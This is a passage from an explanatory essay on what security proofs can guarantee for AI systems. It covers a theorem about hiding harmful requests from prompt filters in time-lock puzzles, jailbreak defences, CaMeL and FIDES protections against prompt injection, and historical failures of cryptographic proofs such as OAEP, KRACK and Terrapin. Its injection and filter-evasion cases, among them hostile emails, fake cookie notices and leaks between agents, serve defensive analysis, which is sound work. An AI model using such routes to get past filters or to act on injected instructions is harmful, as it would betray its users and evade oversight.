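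Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, use cryptography instead. Their main theorem relies on *time-lock puzzles*, which are quick to create but take a long, fixed amount of computation to solve. One such puzzle asks for

$$r^{2^t} \bmod n.$$

The proof uses a puzzle that can be solved only by squaring a number $t$ times in a row modulo $n$, unless the solver knows the two prime factors of $n$. An attacker encrypts a harmful request so that the puzzle's solution unlocks it, then hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in the word choices of an innocent-looking message. A model designed for the purpose extracts the puzzle, solves it and obeys the request. A filter that runs much faster than the model does not have time to solve the puzzle, so it cannot distinguish the message from a harmless one.

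The theorem assumes that such puzzles exist, that the filter is much faster than the model, and that the model can decode hidden requests and will obey them. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model may be contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses have led to real attacks before, including a theft of over $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. That is a fair warning, but the theorem proves only that some possible models defeat every fast prompt filter, not that any model in use does.

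Ball and colleagues also prove that an output filter can fail even if it has more computing power than the model. The proof uses a definition of harm specially constructed so that no efficient filter can recognize harmful outputs. They note that output filtering is easy when harm is easy to recognize. In another version, even a slow prompt filter fails, but only because the model shares a secret key with the attacker and is therefore helping the attacker.

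Their conclusion, that external filters cannot make a model safe, is broader than what they prove. The theorems don't rule out safeguards inside the model, account monitoring, or, if the model isn't cooperating with attackers, a filter as powerful as the model. They also don't contradict erase-and-check, because its guarantee covers 20 added tokens and the theorems cover all possible messages.

### What a small guarantee is worth

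People who build certified defences can reply that a small guarantee is still useful if it is true. Within its limits, erase-and-check would stop even endings produced by future attack software, which people could run without much skill. On Vicuna, an older open model, one automated attack succeeded on 98% of requests. SmoothLLM cut this to 13.9% with two copies of each message, and to below 1% with more. The attack takes about 256,000 queries to produce one ending, while SmoothLLM typically uses at most 20 per message. These results are measured rather than proved, but they show that a defence against a narrow class of attacks can use far fewer queries than the attacks it stops.

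The benefit depends on what attackers do instead. The jailbreaks that Pratap and colleagues collected were already public and took no computation to find, so an attacker who can no longer add gibberish could copy one of them. A defence against one class of attack can also make another more effective, as scrambling did for some of those jailbreaks.

A narrow guarantee may be most useful to testers. Once a proof covers short adversarial endings added to a prompt, and somebody has checked its implementation, red-teamers can spend less time on those endings and more on attacks that use stories, translations or long conversations.

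## Guarantees about the system around the model

An email assistant can do serious harm through its actions, such as sending a private file to a stranger. Ordinary software carries out those actions and can block them. Designers can therefore prove limits on what the assistant does without certifying the model, even if they assume that a hostile message will fool it.

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting the work between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and controls the tools, such as a function that sends email. A quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted text, but has no tools. The privileged model never reads the quarantined model's answers and refers to them by name, as in "show summary 1 to the user".

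This leaves a gap. Suppose the user wants to send Bob a document, and the quarantined model has to extract Bob's address from some meeting notes. Hidden text in the notes could make the model return the attacker's address instead, and the assistant would then send the document to the attacker.

### CaMeL and a hostile email

CaMeL, a 2025 design by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, closes this gap by tracking where each piece of data came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who wants the assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting:

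1. The privileged model receives the request, but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which fetches the email, gets Bob's address from it, and sends a fixed reminder to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the email in a variable that the privileged model cannot read.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. The program accepts only text in the format of an email address.
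4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it. The address came from an untrusted email, so the address is untrusted too.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy. In this example, the assistant may always fetch email but may send it only to trusted recipients. For an unknown address, it can ask the user to approve.

Now suppose the latest email is hostile. If it contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, the instruction has no effect, because the program has no forwarding step and the email cannot add one. If it gives the attacker's address as Bob's, the quarantined model may well return that address, but the policy check then stops the reminder until the user approves the unfamiliar address.

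If the user had asked for a summary of the email, the attacker could have made the summary false, and neither the plan nor the policy would have prevented that.

### What CaMeL guarantees

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, define the guarantee exactly. An agent has *control-flow integrity* if it keeps to a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as the descriptions of its tools. It is *CaMeL-secure* under a policy $S$ if it also enforces $S$ on every tool call. Let $P$ be the plan and $x$ the untrusted text that the agent reads while carrying it out. Then

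$$\text{for every } x:\quad \text{actions}(x)\in\text{paths}(P)\ \text{ and every tool call satisfies } S.$$

This guarantee holds for every $x$, so it still applies if the attacker rewrites the entire email, in any language and at any length. The certificates for safety filters cover changes to only a few tokens, but they concern the verdict on a message, while this guarantee concerns only the agent's actions.

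The text the agent handles can still be false or harmful. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) gives the example of a drafted reply, which an attacker could alter to include private data or new injections aimed at the user's coworkers.

An attacker can also influence which path the agent takes through its plan. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that look at a screen and click. Plans for such agents usually include a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the researchers put a fake cookie notice in an advertisement to send the agent to an attacker's website. They call this *branch steering*. The agent never left its plan, so control-flow integrity held. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) therefore defines a separate property, *data-flow integrity*, which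 requires the outcome to stay within what the user authorised.

A plan can also be so broad that keeping to it gives little protection. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL without policies on a task in which the user told the agent to follow the instructions in a file. The privileged model wrote a program that read each instruction and called whichever tool it named. An attacker who controlled the file could then use any tool the program could call without departing from the plan.

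### Flaws in the software

CaMeL's guarantee is an argument about its design. Garby and colleagues point out that it has no theorem showing that the data tracking is sound, and they found flaws in the interpreter:

- **Skipped steps.** Suppose a program starts by assuming that a customer is rich and corrects this only if the bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips the correction, so CaMeL never marks the answer as secret. An email that goes out only to report rich customers then reveals the balance.
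- **Retries.** CaMeL reruns failed programs from outside the interpreter that does the tracking. Whether an attempt fails can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal all of it.
- **Inserted text.** When a program inserts an untrusted value into a longer piece of text, CaMeL treats the result as trusted.

A hostile email cannot make CaMeL write a program with the first flaw, so an attacker would have to rely on CaMeL writing one by chance. The third flaw is more worrying because programs routinely insert values into text.

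Garby and colleagues built LLMbda, a small programming language that avoids such errors, and proved its security in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Roughly, the theorem is that untrusted data cannot influence anything labelled trusted, and secret data cannot influence public results, except by stopping the program from finishing. A program can override the trust labels, but only through an explicit command that a reviewer can find.

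Protecting each agent separately also fails when agents instruct one another. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents: a coordinator, one that queried a database, and one that sent messages. The user asked them to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. A hostile instruction in the database did not change the first two agents' plans. But the coordinator included the summary, which carried the instruction, in its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as trusted and also emailed the data to an outsider.

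Under mild assumptions, they prove that any such system with more than one agent and an untrusted data source has this weakness. Their repair sends data separately from instructions, in variables that the receiving agent's planner cannot read. They tested five models on 949 attacked tasks each. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with separately protected agents, and never with the repair. An evaluator who relied on the success rate might have accepted the separately protected agents, although the guarantee had already failed.

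### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system designed by Microsoft researchers that tracks information without fixing the whole plan in advance. FIDES gives every piece of data two labels, one for whether it is trusted and one for who may read it. Combined data gets the stricter labels. If Ann and Bob may read one document, and Bob and Carl another, only Bob may read a text based on both.

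FIDES can enforce two general policies:

1. A consequential action, such as a payment, may go ahead only if the decision to take it and all its details come from trusted data.
2. Information may go out through a channel only if $R \subseteq S$, where $R$ is the set of people who receive it and $S$ is the set of people who may read it.

The planner chooses one step at a time. As in CaMeL, software hides untrusted results from the planner by storing them in variables. The planner may open a variable, but its later decisions then count as untrusted, so the first policy blocks any consequential actions it chooses.

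Some tasks need a compromise because the planner's decisions depend on untrusted data. To decide whether to create a calendar entry, for example, the planner has to know if any email requests a meeting. A quarantined model can read the emails and answer only yes or no. An attacker can still make that answer wrong, but a single bit can't carry new instructions, so a policy can reasonably let the planner use the answer.

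Costa and colleagues show that label tracking can enforce *explicit secrecy*, which means secret data does not flow directly into public outputs. An observer might still learn something from the timing or order of the agent's actions. Preventing that too would rule out almost every public action after the agent reads a secret.

*SPA* (2026) compares uniform label rules like these with detailed policies for each tool. Detailed policies can express more, but the guarantee then depends on every policy being correct and complete.

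### The cost in completed tasks

AgentDojo is a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings and attacks hidden in the data. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Other teams later found much larger drops in task completion. In *AgentSys* (2026), CaMeL cut completion from 63.5% to 30.0% with GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, and cut the attack success rate from 30.7% to zero. *SecureClaw* (2026) adapted CaMeL to its own test setup, where all 629 attacks failed but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks.

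Both papers propose rival designs, so their teams had little reason to make CaMeL perform as well as possible. CaMeL also needs careful setup. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to document the format of every tool's output because the planner writes code to handle results it never receives. On a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They had set no policies, and adding them would probably have reduced completion further.

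Garby and colleagues tested how policies affect performance on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 66.7% of the tasks without policy checks and 37.5% with them. In about two thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attack required an action that would never appear in the plan, so the policies mattered only in the rest. An agent written in LLMbda completed 75% of the tasks with its checks on, partly because its planner could approve specific uses of untrusted data before reading any. Across three models, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 attacked runs.

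The table gives Costa and colleagues' results for GPT-4o on AgentDojo without attacks. "Labels only" means an ordinary agent with the same policy checks but no hidden variables.

| Setting | No protection | Labels only | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

In the reported tests, 152 attacks succeeded against the unprotected agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off, and none with the checks on. Many of the failed banking tasks asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is supposed to block. OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, made fewer mistakes with the variables and completed more tasks.

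Less predictable tasks may be harder to protect. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested several defences with GPT-4o on more open-ended tasks and found much larger losses than on AgentDojo. Foerster and colleagues' screen-reading agent kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. Its plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with 4 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo.

### Labels and policies in use

In May 2026 Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an agent that sorts bug reports on a public website. A hostile report contains instructions to read a file of passwords and post them as a comment. The file's contents are labeled "private" and the commenting tool accepts only public data, so the software blocks the comment even if the model follows the instructions.

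This protection depends on developers labelling their data correctly. If they forget to label a tool, FIDES treats its output as trusted and public. A hostile web page could then count as a trusted source, and the policy checks would let the attack through even while working as designed.

Policies can also go out of date. O'Reilly's *beyond prompt injection* describes an attack on Salesforce's software that sent data to a web domain on the company's list of trusted destinations. The domain's registration had expired, and the researchers had bought it for about five dollars.

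Microsoft's example lets the user override a blocked action, but Willison warns that people who face constant approval requests may start to approve everything.

### Which rules can be written exactly

Prompt injection often leads to an action that breaks an exact rule about sources and destinations, such as "Never pay an account whose number came only from untrusted text." Software can enforce this rule by checking the tool, the account number and the label that records where the number came from, without recognising the attack or understanding the message.

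These checks don't help when the user is the attacker. CaMeL and FIDES treat the user's request as trusted, so if somebody asks for help with a nerve agent, the system will protect that request from interference by others. The harm depends on what the answer means and what the reader can do with it. Nobody has an exact rule for "text that would help someone make a nerve agent", and a classifier used instead will miss some harmful text.

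Some injections also break no exact rule. In both successful attacks on the LLMbda agent, the user told it to read a file and make the payment described there, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a fraudulent request. Software can block every payment that depends on a file, but to block only the fraudulent ones it would have to judge whether a bill is genuine. Garby and colleagues call this the "semantic limit" of such defences, and note that CaMeL's threat model excludes the same kind of attack. Screen-reading agents have a similar problem, because a click can close a window or delete a file depending on what is under the pointer.

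Exact rules can prevent some misuse. For example, a service can allow only verified security professionals to use a network-scanning tool, and software can enforce that rule regardless of what the model writes. But such a rule restricts access to a tool, so it cannot stop a chatbot from explaining something dangerous in plain text.

A standard could therefore require proof that untrusted text cannot make an agent pay a new recipient. The specification would have to list the trusted sources, the tools that can make payments, the policy for each tool, and who may approve exceptions. A reviewer would need to check that list as carefully as the proof, because the proof assumes the list is correct.

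## Security proofs in software that later failed

Cryptographers and software engineers have been proving security properties for decades, so there is a record of how their proofs fail. A proof in cryptography is usually a *reduction*. The designers define a game that represents an attack, such as telling which of two messages somebody encrypted. They then show how to turn any program that wins the game into one that solves a hard mathematical problem, such as factoring a large number, so nobody can win the game unless the problem can be solved.

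The argument in a security proof may contain a mistake, the security game may leave out something real attackers can do, or the problem assumed to be hard may turn out to be easy. Each of these has happened to widely used or widely trusted software.

### Mistakes in the proof

In 1994 Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway published OAEP, a way of scrambling a message before encrypting it. It works with any *trapdoor permutation*, a function that anyone can compute but only the holder of a secret key can reverse. RSA is the best-known example, and RSA-OAEP became the industry standard for RSA encryption. Most people in the field believed that OAEP had been proved secure against *adaptive chosen-ciphertext attacks*, in which the attacker can have any encrypted message decrypted except the one they want to read.

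*OAEP Reconsidered* (Shoup, 2001) showed that nobody had proved the OAEP encryption scheme secure against an attacker who can still have other messages decrypted after seeing the encrypted target message. The 1994 paper that introduced OAEP proved a technical property and claimed, without proof, that this security followed from it. The property implied security only against a weaker attacker, who loses access to decryption before seeing the encrypted target message.

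The gap is easiest to see in the formulas. To encrypt a message $x$, OAEP picks a random string $r$ and computes

$$s = G(r)\oplus(x\,\|\,0\ldots0),\qquad t = H(s)\oplus r.$$

Here $G$ and $H$ are public hash functions, $\oplus$ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ, and $\|$ joins two strings. The zeros let the receiver detect tampering. OAEP then applies the trapdoor permutation to $s$ and $t$ together. Now suppose an attacker could alter the hidden $s$ and $t$ inside an encrypted message like this:

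$$s' = s\oplus(\Delta\,\|\,0\ldots0),\qquad t' = t\oplus H(s)\oplus H(s').$$

The receiver would calculate $H(s')\oplus t'$, which equals the original $r$. The zeros would be intact, so the receiver would accept the message $x\oplus\Delta$. The attacker could ask for the altered ciphertext to be decrypted, flip the bits in $\Delta$ back, and read $x$. The 1994 argument assumed that anyone who makes a valid ciphertext must have computed $G(r)$, but this attacker never computes it because the original sender already did.

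Whether an attacker can make that alteration depends on the permutation. Shoup constructed a hypothetical one that allows it, which rules out any proof that treats the permutation as a black box. RSA is different, and Shoup sketched a proof for RSA-OAEP with one setting, which other cryptographers soon extended to all settings. The standard was therefore secure, but "essentially by accident, rather than by design". Shoup also published a repaired version, OAEP+, which is about as fast and has a complete proof.

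OCB2, a method of *authenticated encryption*, failed more seriously. Authenticated encryption hides a message and detects changes to it. OCB2's designer presented it with a security proof in 2004, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted it in 2009. In 2018, Inoue and Minematsu showed in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* that an attacker can forge messages after seeing a single encrypted message, provided the attacker knows almost all of its contents. They confirmed that the attack works on OCB2's reference code.

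The mistake was in how OCB2 used one of its components. Inoue, Iwata and colleagues explain in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (2019) that this component is secure only under certain restrictions, which OCB2 doesn't always respect. The component has two modes, and using both with the same setting is not allowed. OCB2 uses one mode for the last block of a message and the other for the rest. If an attacker sends a shortened message, a block from the middle becomes the last one, and the receiver processes it in the other mode with the same setting.

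The first paper stated that the attack did not break OCB2's privacy. By mid-November 2018, Iwata's *Plaintext Recovery Attack of OCB2* had extended the attack to reading messages, provided the attacker can also have messages of their choice encrypted and decrypted. ISO later removed OCB2 from the standard. The newer OCB3 was unaffected, and the cryptographer Bernstein (2018) noted that OCB's designer had been recommending it for years, but Bernstein still called the story "terrifying". Neither the published proof nor the standards body's approval exposed the mistake in 14 years, which should worry anyone who treats the two as independent checks.

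### Wi-Fi and the reinstalled key

The WPA2 protocol encrypts Wi-Fi traffic. A device and an access point first exchange four messages, called a handshake, to agree on a key. They then encrypt each packet with that key and a counter that must never repeat. In a 2005 security analysis, Changhua He and colleagues found that the handshake produced a secret key even if an attacker tampered with the messages. Other researchers had proved that the encryption was secure as long as the counter never repeated.

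In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens broke WPA2 with an attack they named KRACK:

1. The device receives the third handshake message, installs the key, sets its counter to zero and starts sending encrypted packets.
2. The attacker blocks the device's reply, the fourth message.
3. The access point assumes that its third message got lost and sends it again.
4. The device installs the same key again and resets the counter to zero, so it starts to repeat counter values.

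The cipher combines each message $m$ with a string $k$ that depends only on the key and the counter. If two messages use the same $k$, then

$$(m_1\oplus k)\oplus(m_2\oplus k) = m_1\oplus m_2,$$

and an attacker who knows or guesses one message can read the other.

All the claims in the 2005 analysis were still true, because the attacker never learned the key. But the analysis didn't cover when a device installs the key, and the encryption proofs assumed that the counter would not repeat. Vanhoef (2017) notes in the slides for *Key Reinstallation Attacks* that the combination "was not proven secure."

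Matthew Green, a cryptographer, puts much of the blame on IEEE, the body that wrote the Wi-Fi standard, in *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017). Its committees met in private, and researchers could get some of its standards for free only six months after publication, when manufacturers had already built them into products. Green adds that analysing the two parts together is "just plain hard". A commenter disagreed, arguing that if IEEE had required a joint proof before approving the protocol, somebody would easily have written one and found the flaw.

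The repairs suggest that Green was closer to the truth. Vanhoef and Piessens proposed a fix in 2017, and IEEE adopted a slightly different one. In 2018 Vanhoef and Piessens got around both. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger published the first proof of the patched protocol in 2020, in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11’s WPA2*. They modelled the handshake together with the encryption and related features, such as a sleep mode. They worked from a standard of over 3,000 pages and used Tamarin, a program that searches for proofs and attacks automatically.

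Cremers and colleagues also checked their model using a method that could be applied to other proofs. The model reproduced the KRACK attacks without the fixes, and Tamarin proved that the keys stayed secret once certain fixes were restored. If a model can't reproduce a known attack on an unpatched system, there is little reason to trust its results for the patched one.

### Three rounds of proofs for SSH

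Administrators use SSH to log in to servers remotely. In 2002 Bellare and two colleagues analysed how it encrypts data. They found a theoretical weakness in SSH as specified, and proved that several slightly modified versions were secure.

In 2009, Albrecht, Paterson and Watson, in *Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH*, found a way to read parts of encrypted messages. SSH encrypts the length of each packet along with its contents, so the server has to decrypt the first block before it knows how much data to expect. Let $c$ be a block that the attacker has captured, $c_{\text{prev}}$ the block before it, $p$ its hidden content and $D$ the decryption function. In the usual mode at the time,

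$$p = c_{\text{prev}}\oplus D(c).$$

The attacker sends $c$ again as the start of a new packet, after some other block $c'$. The server decrypts it to $p' = c'\oplus D(c)$ and treats the first 32 bits as a length. The attacker then sends more data, one block at a time, until the server reports that the packet has failed its integrity check. The amount of data reveals those 32 bits of $p'$, and since

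$$p = p'\oplus c'\oplus c_{\text{prev}},$$

it also reveals 32 bits of the original message.

In practice the attack rarely worked. OpenSSH, the most popular implementation of SSH, rejected implausible lengths, which cut the chance of success to about 1 in 262,000. Each failure also ended the connection. Against an unmodified server, Albrecht and colleagues recovered 14 bits several times but never 32.

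The model in the 2002 proof had no length field, only one kind of error message, and an attacker who delivered whole packets. One of the modified versions that the 2002 paper proved secure would have been at least as easy to attack as the original if OpenSSH had adopted it in the obvious way. If somebody sent the same password over many connections, an attacker would have been certain to get 32 bits of it within about 16,400 connections. Three other versions from the paper resisted the attack, but Albrecht and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove them secure.

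OpenSSH changed its default encryption, and *Plaintext-Dependent Decryption* (Paterson and Watson, 2010) proved one mode secure in a model that included the missing features. But many servers kept the old settings. *A Surfeit of SSH Cipher Suites* (2016) reported an internet-wide scan that found 130,980 OpenSSH servers still vulnerable to the 2009 attack. It also gave proofs for newer modes that had become popular.

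Then came Terrapin. SSH numbers its packets so that both sides notice if one goes missing. Bäumer, Brinkmann and Schwenk (2023), in *Terrapin Attack*, found that an attacker in the middle could remove packets anyway:

1. Before encryption starts, the attacker inserts a message that the receiver will ignore. The receiver's count is now one too high.
2. Encryption starts, but SSH doesn't reset the counts.
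3. The attacker deletes the first encrypted packet. The two counts agree again, so every later packet passes the check.

This let an attacker remove the message that turns on certain security features, including a new protection against guessing passwords from keystroke timing. About 72% of SSH servers on the internet supported a vulnerable mode.

The 2016 proofs assumed that both counts were zero when encryption started. Bäumer and colleagues point out that readers couldn't see this assumption because the paper left out the pseudocode containing it. An earlier computer-aided proof came close to revealing the attack. Its software couldn't keep track of counters, so the researchers let the attacker choose them, but they didn't check whether packets could go missing.

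Bäumer and colleagues warned 33 software vendors, and 28 had published a fix by February 2024. A scan that January found over 3.4 million patched servers, out of more than 15 million on the open internet.

Schwenk, Bäumer and Brinkmann have since built a model in which the attacker can set the counts (*Formally Modeling the Terrapin Attack on SSH*, 2026). The table gives their results for seven of the eight modes they studied. The columns show what the attacker knows or controls besides the counts.

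| Encryption mode | Sees only encrypted data | Also learns the messages | Also chooses the messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES-GCM | Secure | Secure | Secure |
| Encrypt-and-MAC with CBC | Secure | Secure | Broken |
| Encrypt-and-MAC with CTR | Secure | Broken | Broken |
| ChaCha20-Poly1305 and three encrypt-then-MAC modes | Broken | Broken | Broken |

The last row includes modes that SSH's developers added to improve on the older encrypt-and-MAC design. Three of the modes in this table could truthfully be called "proved secure", but the description would be misleading for two of them unless it included the relevant column heading.

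### seL4 and flaws in the processor

A *microkernel* is the small core of an operating system that keeps programs apart. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues) describes the proofs for one called seL4. These proofs, which were checked by software, show that seL4's source code does what its specification requires, that the compiled program matches the source code, and that the kernel enforces its access rules. Another proof, from 2013, showed that programs can't pass secrets to each other by storing data in the kernel.

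In January 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in common processors. To save time, a processor often runs instructions before checking whether it should. If it should not have run them, it discards the results, but traces remain in its *cache*, a small, fast memory. A malicious program can detect these traces by timing its own memory accesses, and use them to work out data it has no permission to read. *Crisis*, a post by the seL4 team at CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, reported that Meltdown also affected seL4 and that a patch was in progress.

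The proofs had never covered this. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* explains that the confidentiality proof applies only to channels visible in its model of the hardware, which excludes timing channels. It adds that proofs about information flow "can never be absolute". A careful customer could have learned about these limits from the project itself, whereas users of WPA2 or SSH had no such warning.

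A known exclusion from a proof can still be hard to remove. *Time Protection* (2018), a proposal for closing timing channels, treats separation in memory as solved and separation in time as an open problem. According to CSIRO, dividing the processor's shared resources between groups of programs would have made systems harder to attack with Spectre, but would not have stopped Meltdown. Some processors also lack the instructions needed to clear their internal state between programs, which no improvement to the kernel's proof can fix.

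### A hard problem that was easy

SIKE was a method for agreeing on a secret key, designed to resist quantum computers. Each side starts at an *elliptic curve*, a mathematical object used in much of modern cryptography, and takes a secret path to another curve. It publishes the curve it reached and the positions of a few points carried along the path. The other side needs those points to work out the shared key. SIKE's security proof assumed that nobody could use the published information to find the path.

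This belief had some basis. David Jao and Luca De Feo had proposed the underlying scheme, SIDH, in 2011. Each version of SIKE fixes a large prime number $p$, and according to Castryck and Decru's 2023 conference slides, the best general attack on an ordinary computer took on the order of $\sqrt[4]{p}$ steps. For the smallest version, with a 434-bit prime, that is about 2<sup>108</sup> steps, far more than any computer could perform. On 5 July 2022, NIST advanced SIKE to the fourth round of its competition for new encryption standards.

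Before the end of that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru had broken it. A forum post by Doge Protocol (2022), *Key recovery attack on SIDH*, quotes the first version of their paper, in which one processor core recovered a key in about 62 minutes. In the final version, *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH*, they report about ten minutes for the smallest version of the scheme and three and a quarter hours for the largest, so longer keys would not have prevented the attack.

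Castryck and Decru's attack guesses a short piece of the secret path and uses the extra points to test the guess. A theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997 predicts a very unusual result if the guess is right, and a wrong guess almost never produces that result. The attack then repeats this for the next piece. Kani's theorem was 14 years older than SIDH, but nobody had publicly connected the two.

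SIKE's designers accepted that it was insecure. Researchers have proposed a variant that might resist the attack, though Castryck and Decru call it impractical. Other schemes that use paths between curves but don't publish the points, such as CSIDH and SQISign, were unaffected. SIKE's proof was still valid, but it gave no assurance of security once its assumption turned out to be false.

### What usually went wrong

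This section covers seven cases, counting the 2009 attack and Terrapin separately. In four, the proof was correct but its model left out what the attackers used. Two proofs contained mistakes, and one relied on a false assumption.

In OCB2, KRACK and Terrapin, a proof for one part relied on a condition that the rest of the system was supposed to meet, such as a counter that starts at zero or never repeats. Nobody had checked that the rest of the system met it. Erase-and-check depends on a similar condition about how software splits text into tokens.

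Researchers took seven years to find the gap in OAEP's proof, 12 to find KRACK and 14 to find the attack on OCB2, even though these were popular designs that many experts had studied. The absence of a known flaw in a proof published last year is therefore weak evidence that the proof is sound.

These cases do not show how often security proofs fail. They are famous because the proofs failed, and nobody has counted the proofs that held up. Even with a full count, we would need to know how often similar software without a proof fails and how hard people had tried to break each design. A fairer test examines verified and unverified software with the same methods.

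### Two studies of verified software

Xuejun Yang and colleagues ran such a test on compilers, the programs that translate source code into instructions for a processor. Their 2011 study used Csmith, their tool for generating random C programs. They translated each program with several compilers and ran the results. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler had made a mistake.

"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" (2011) reports more than 325 previously unknown bugs found over three years. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. The compilers included CompCert, which has a computer-checked proof that its main translation steps preserve a program's meaning. Its early failures came from outside those steps. Some were in the unverified code that first reads the program. In another case, CompCert produced numbers too large for the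 processor's instructions to hold. Its model of the processor left out this limit because its developers expected the next tool to catch the problem.

After the developers fixed these bugs, Yang and colleagues spent about six years of processor time looking for wrong translations in the newest version of CompCert and found none. They had found errors in the middle stages of all the other compilers they tested. Random testing can miss rare bugs, and nobody was attacking CompCert deliberately, but the result is good evidence that the proof removed a kind of error that conventional development hadn't.

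In a 2017 study, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues looked for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems with computer-checked proofs. All three are *distributed systems*, in which several computers have to keep their data consistent. The researchers found 16 bugs by reading and testing the code. Some could crash a server or give users wrong results.

| Where the bug was | Bugs |
|---|---|
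| Unverified code connecting the system to the network, disk and operating system | 11 |
| The specification | 3 |
| The verification tools | 2 |
| The verified protocols | 0 |

One of the bugs in the tools could make them approve an incorrect program if something interrupted them at the wrong moment. Fonseca and colleagues then built a toolkit that focuses on the boundary between verified and unverified code, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. The proofs were therefore useful, partly because testers could use them to decide where to look. But a server crash affects users the same way whichever side of the boundary the bug is on.

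The results of both studies fit the pattern in the famous cases. They are better evidence than those cases because the researchers chose the software before they knew what they would find. But the studies cover only four verified programs, all examined more than nine years ago.

### The dispute over "provable security"

Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes started a long argument among cryptographers with *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, which they first circulated in 2004. They objected to the term "provable security" because "proof" suggests certainty, while these theorems depend on a model and an unproved assumption, and they preferred the term "reductionist" arguments. OAEP was one of their main examples, because a mistake in that prominent result had gone unnoticed for years. They suspected that few people read these long, technical proofs closely.

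Their criticism also applies to proofs without mistakes. Suppose a reduction turns an attack that takes $T$ steps into a solution of the hard problem that takes $L\times T$ steps. If the problem needs at least $W$ steps, the proof guarantees only that

$$T \ge \frac{W}{L}.$$

With $W = 2^{80}$ and $L = 2^{60}$, the proof guarantees only that an attack needs about a million steps, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second. The scheme may be much stronger than that, but the proof doesn't show it. Shoup had already written that the general reductions for OAEP and OAEP+ gave no meaningful guarantee for RSA with 1,024-bit keys, a common size at the time. The reduction in the proof that re-established RSA-OAEP's security is even less efficient.

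Oded Goldreich, a theoretical computer scientist, replied sharply to Koblitz and Menezes in a 2006 essay, *On Post-Modern Cryptography*. He argued that they had blamed a whole method for mistakes in particular papers and for readers who took theorems to mean more than they did. He held that cryptography needs exact definitions and rigorous arguments, and that bad proofs should be replaced with better ones.

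The OAEP case supports both the criticism and this reply. Shoup found the gap by checking the proof, showed why the usual methods couldn't fill it, and repaired the scheme. Designers without a proof would have had nothing so exact to check. Schwenk and colleagues' model also did more than confirm what people knew about Terrapin, since their paper presents a new attack on a mode that had seemed unaffected.

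SSH is harder for defenders of security proofs to explain. Researchers improved the model after the 2009 attack, as Goldreich would recommend, but the next proofs did not cover the Terrapin attack. Albrecht and colleagues valued proofs, but had already asked in 2009 how anyone could know that a change backed by a proof had really fixed SSH. The later history suggests that nobody could know this, at least from the theorem alone.

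Koblitz and Menezes were right about how outsiders understand the word "proof", and Goldreich was right that abandoning proofs would make things worse. The disagreement makes little practical difference to someone deciding whether to rely on a proof, who has to read the definitions and compare them with the running system either way. Readers of the 2016 SSH proofs couldn't make that comparison, because the published paper omitted the line that set the counters to zero.

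## Product certificates and cryptographic strength levels

Few buyers of passport chips or encrypted disks could check a security proof against the product. Governments therefore have specialists examine such products and issue certificates. For the algorithms inside them, cryptographers estimate how much work the best known attack would take. Both methods define "secure enough" mainly by testing, and both have a decades-long record.

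### What evaluators check

*Common Criteria* is an international standard for evaluating security products. The manufacturer writes a *security target*, a document that lists what the product protects, the threats it resists and the assumptions about its surroundings. A licensed laboratory checks the product against this document. A government body, such as Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

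The manufacturer chooses one of seven *evaluation assurance levels* (EALs). Evaluators look for weaknesses at every level, but at higher levels they have to consider stronger attackers.

| Level | Official description | Attacker considered |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | Basic |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | Basic |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Basic |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Enhanced-basic |
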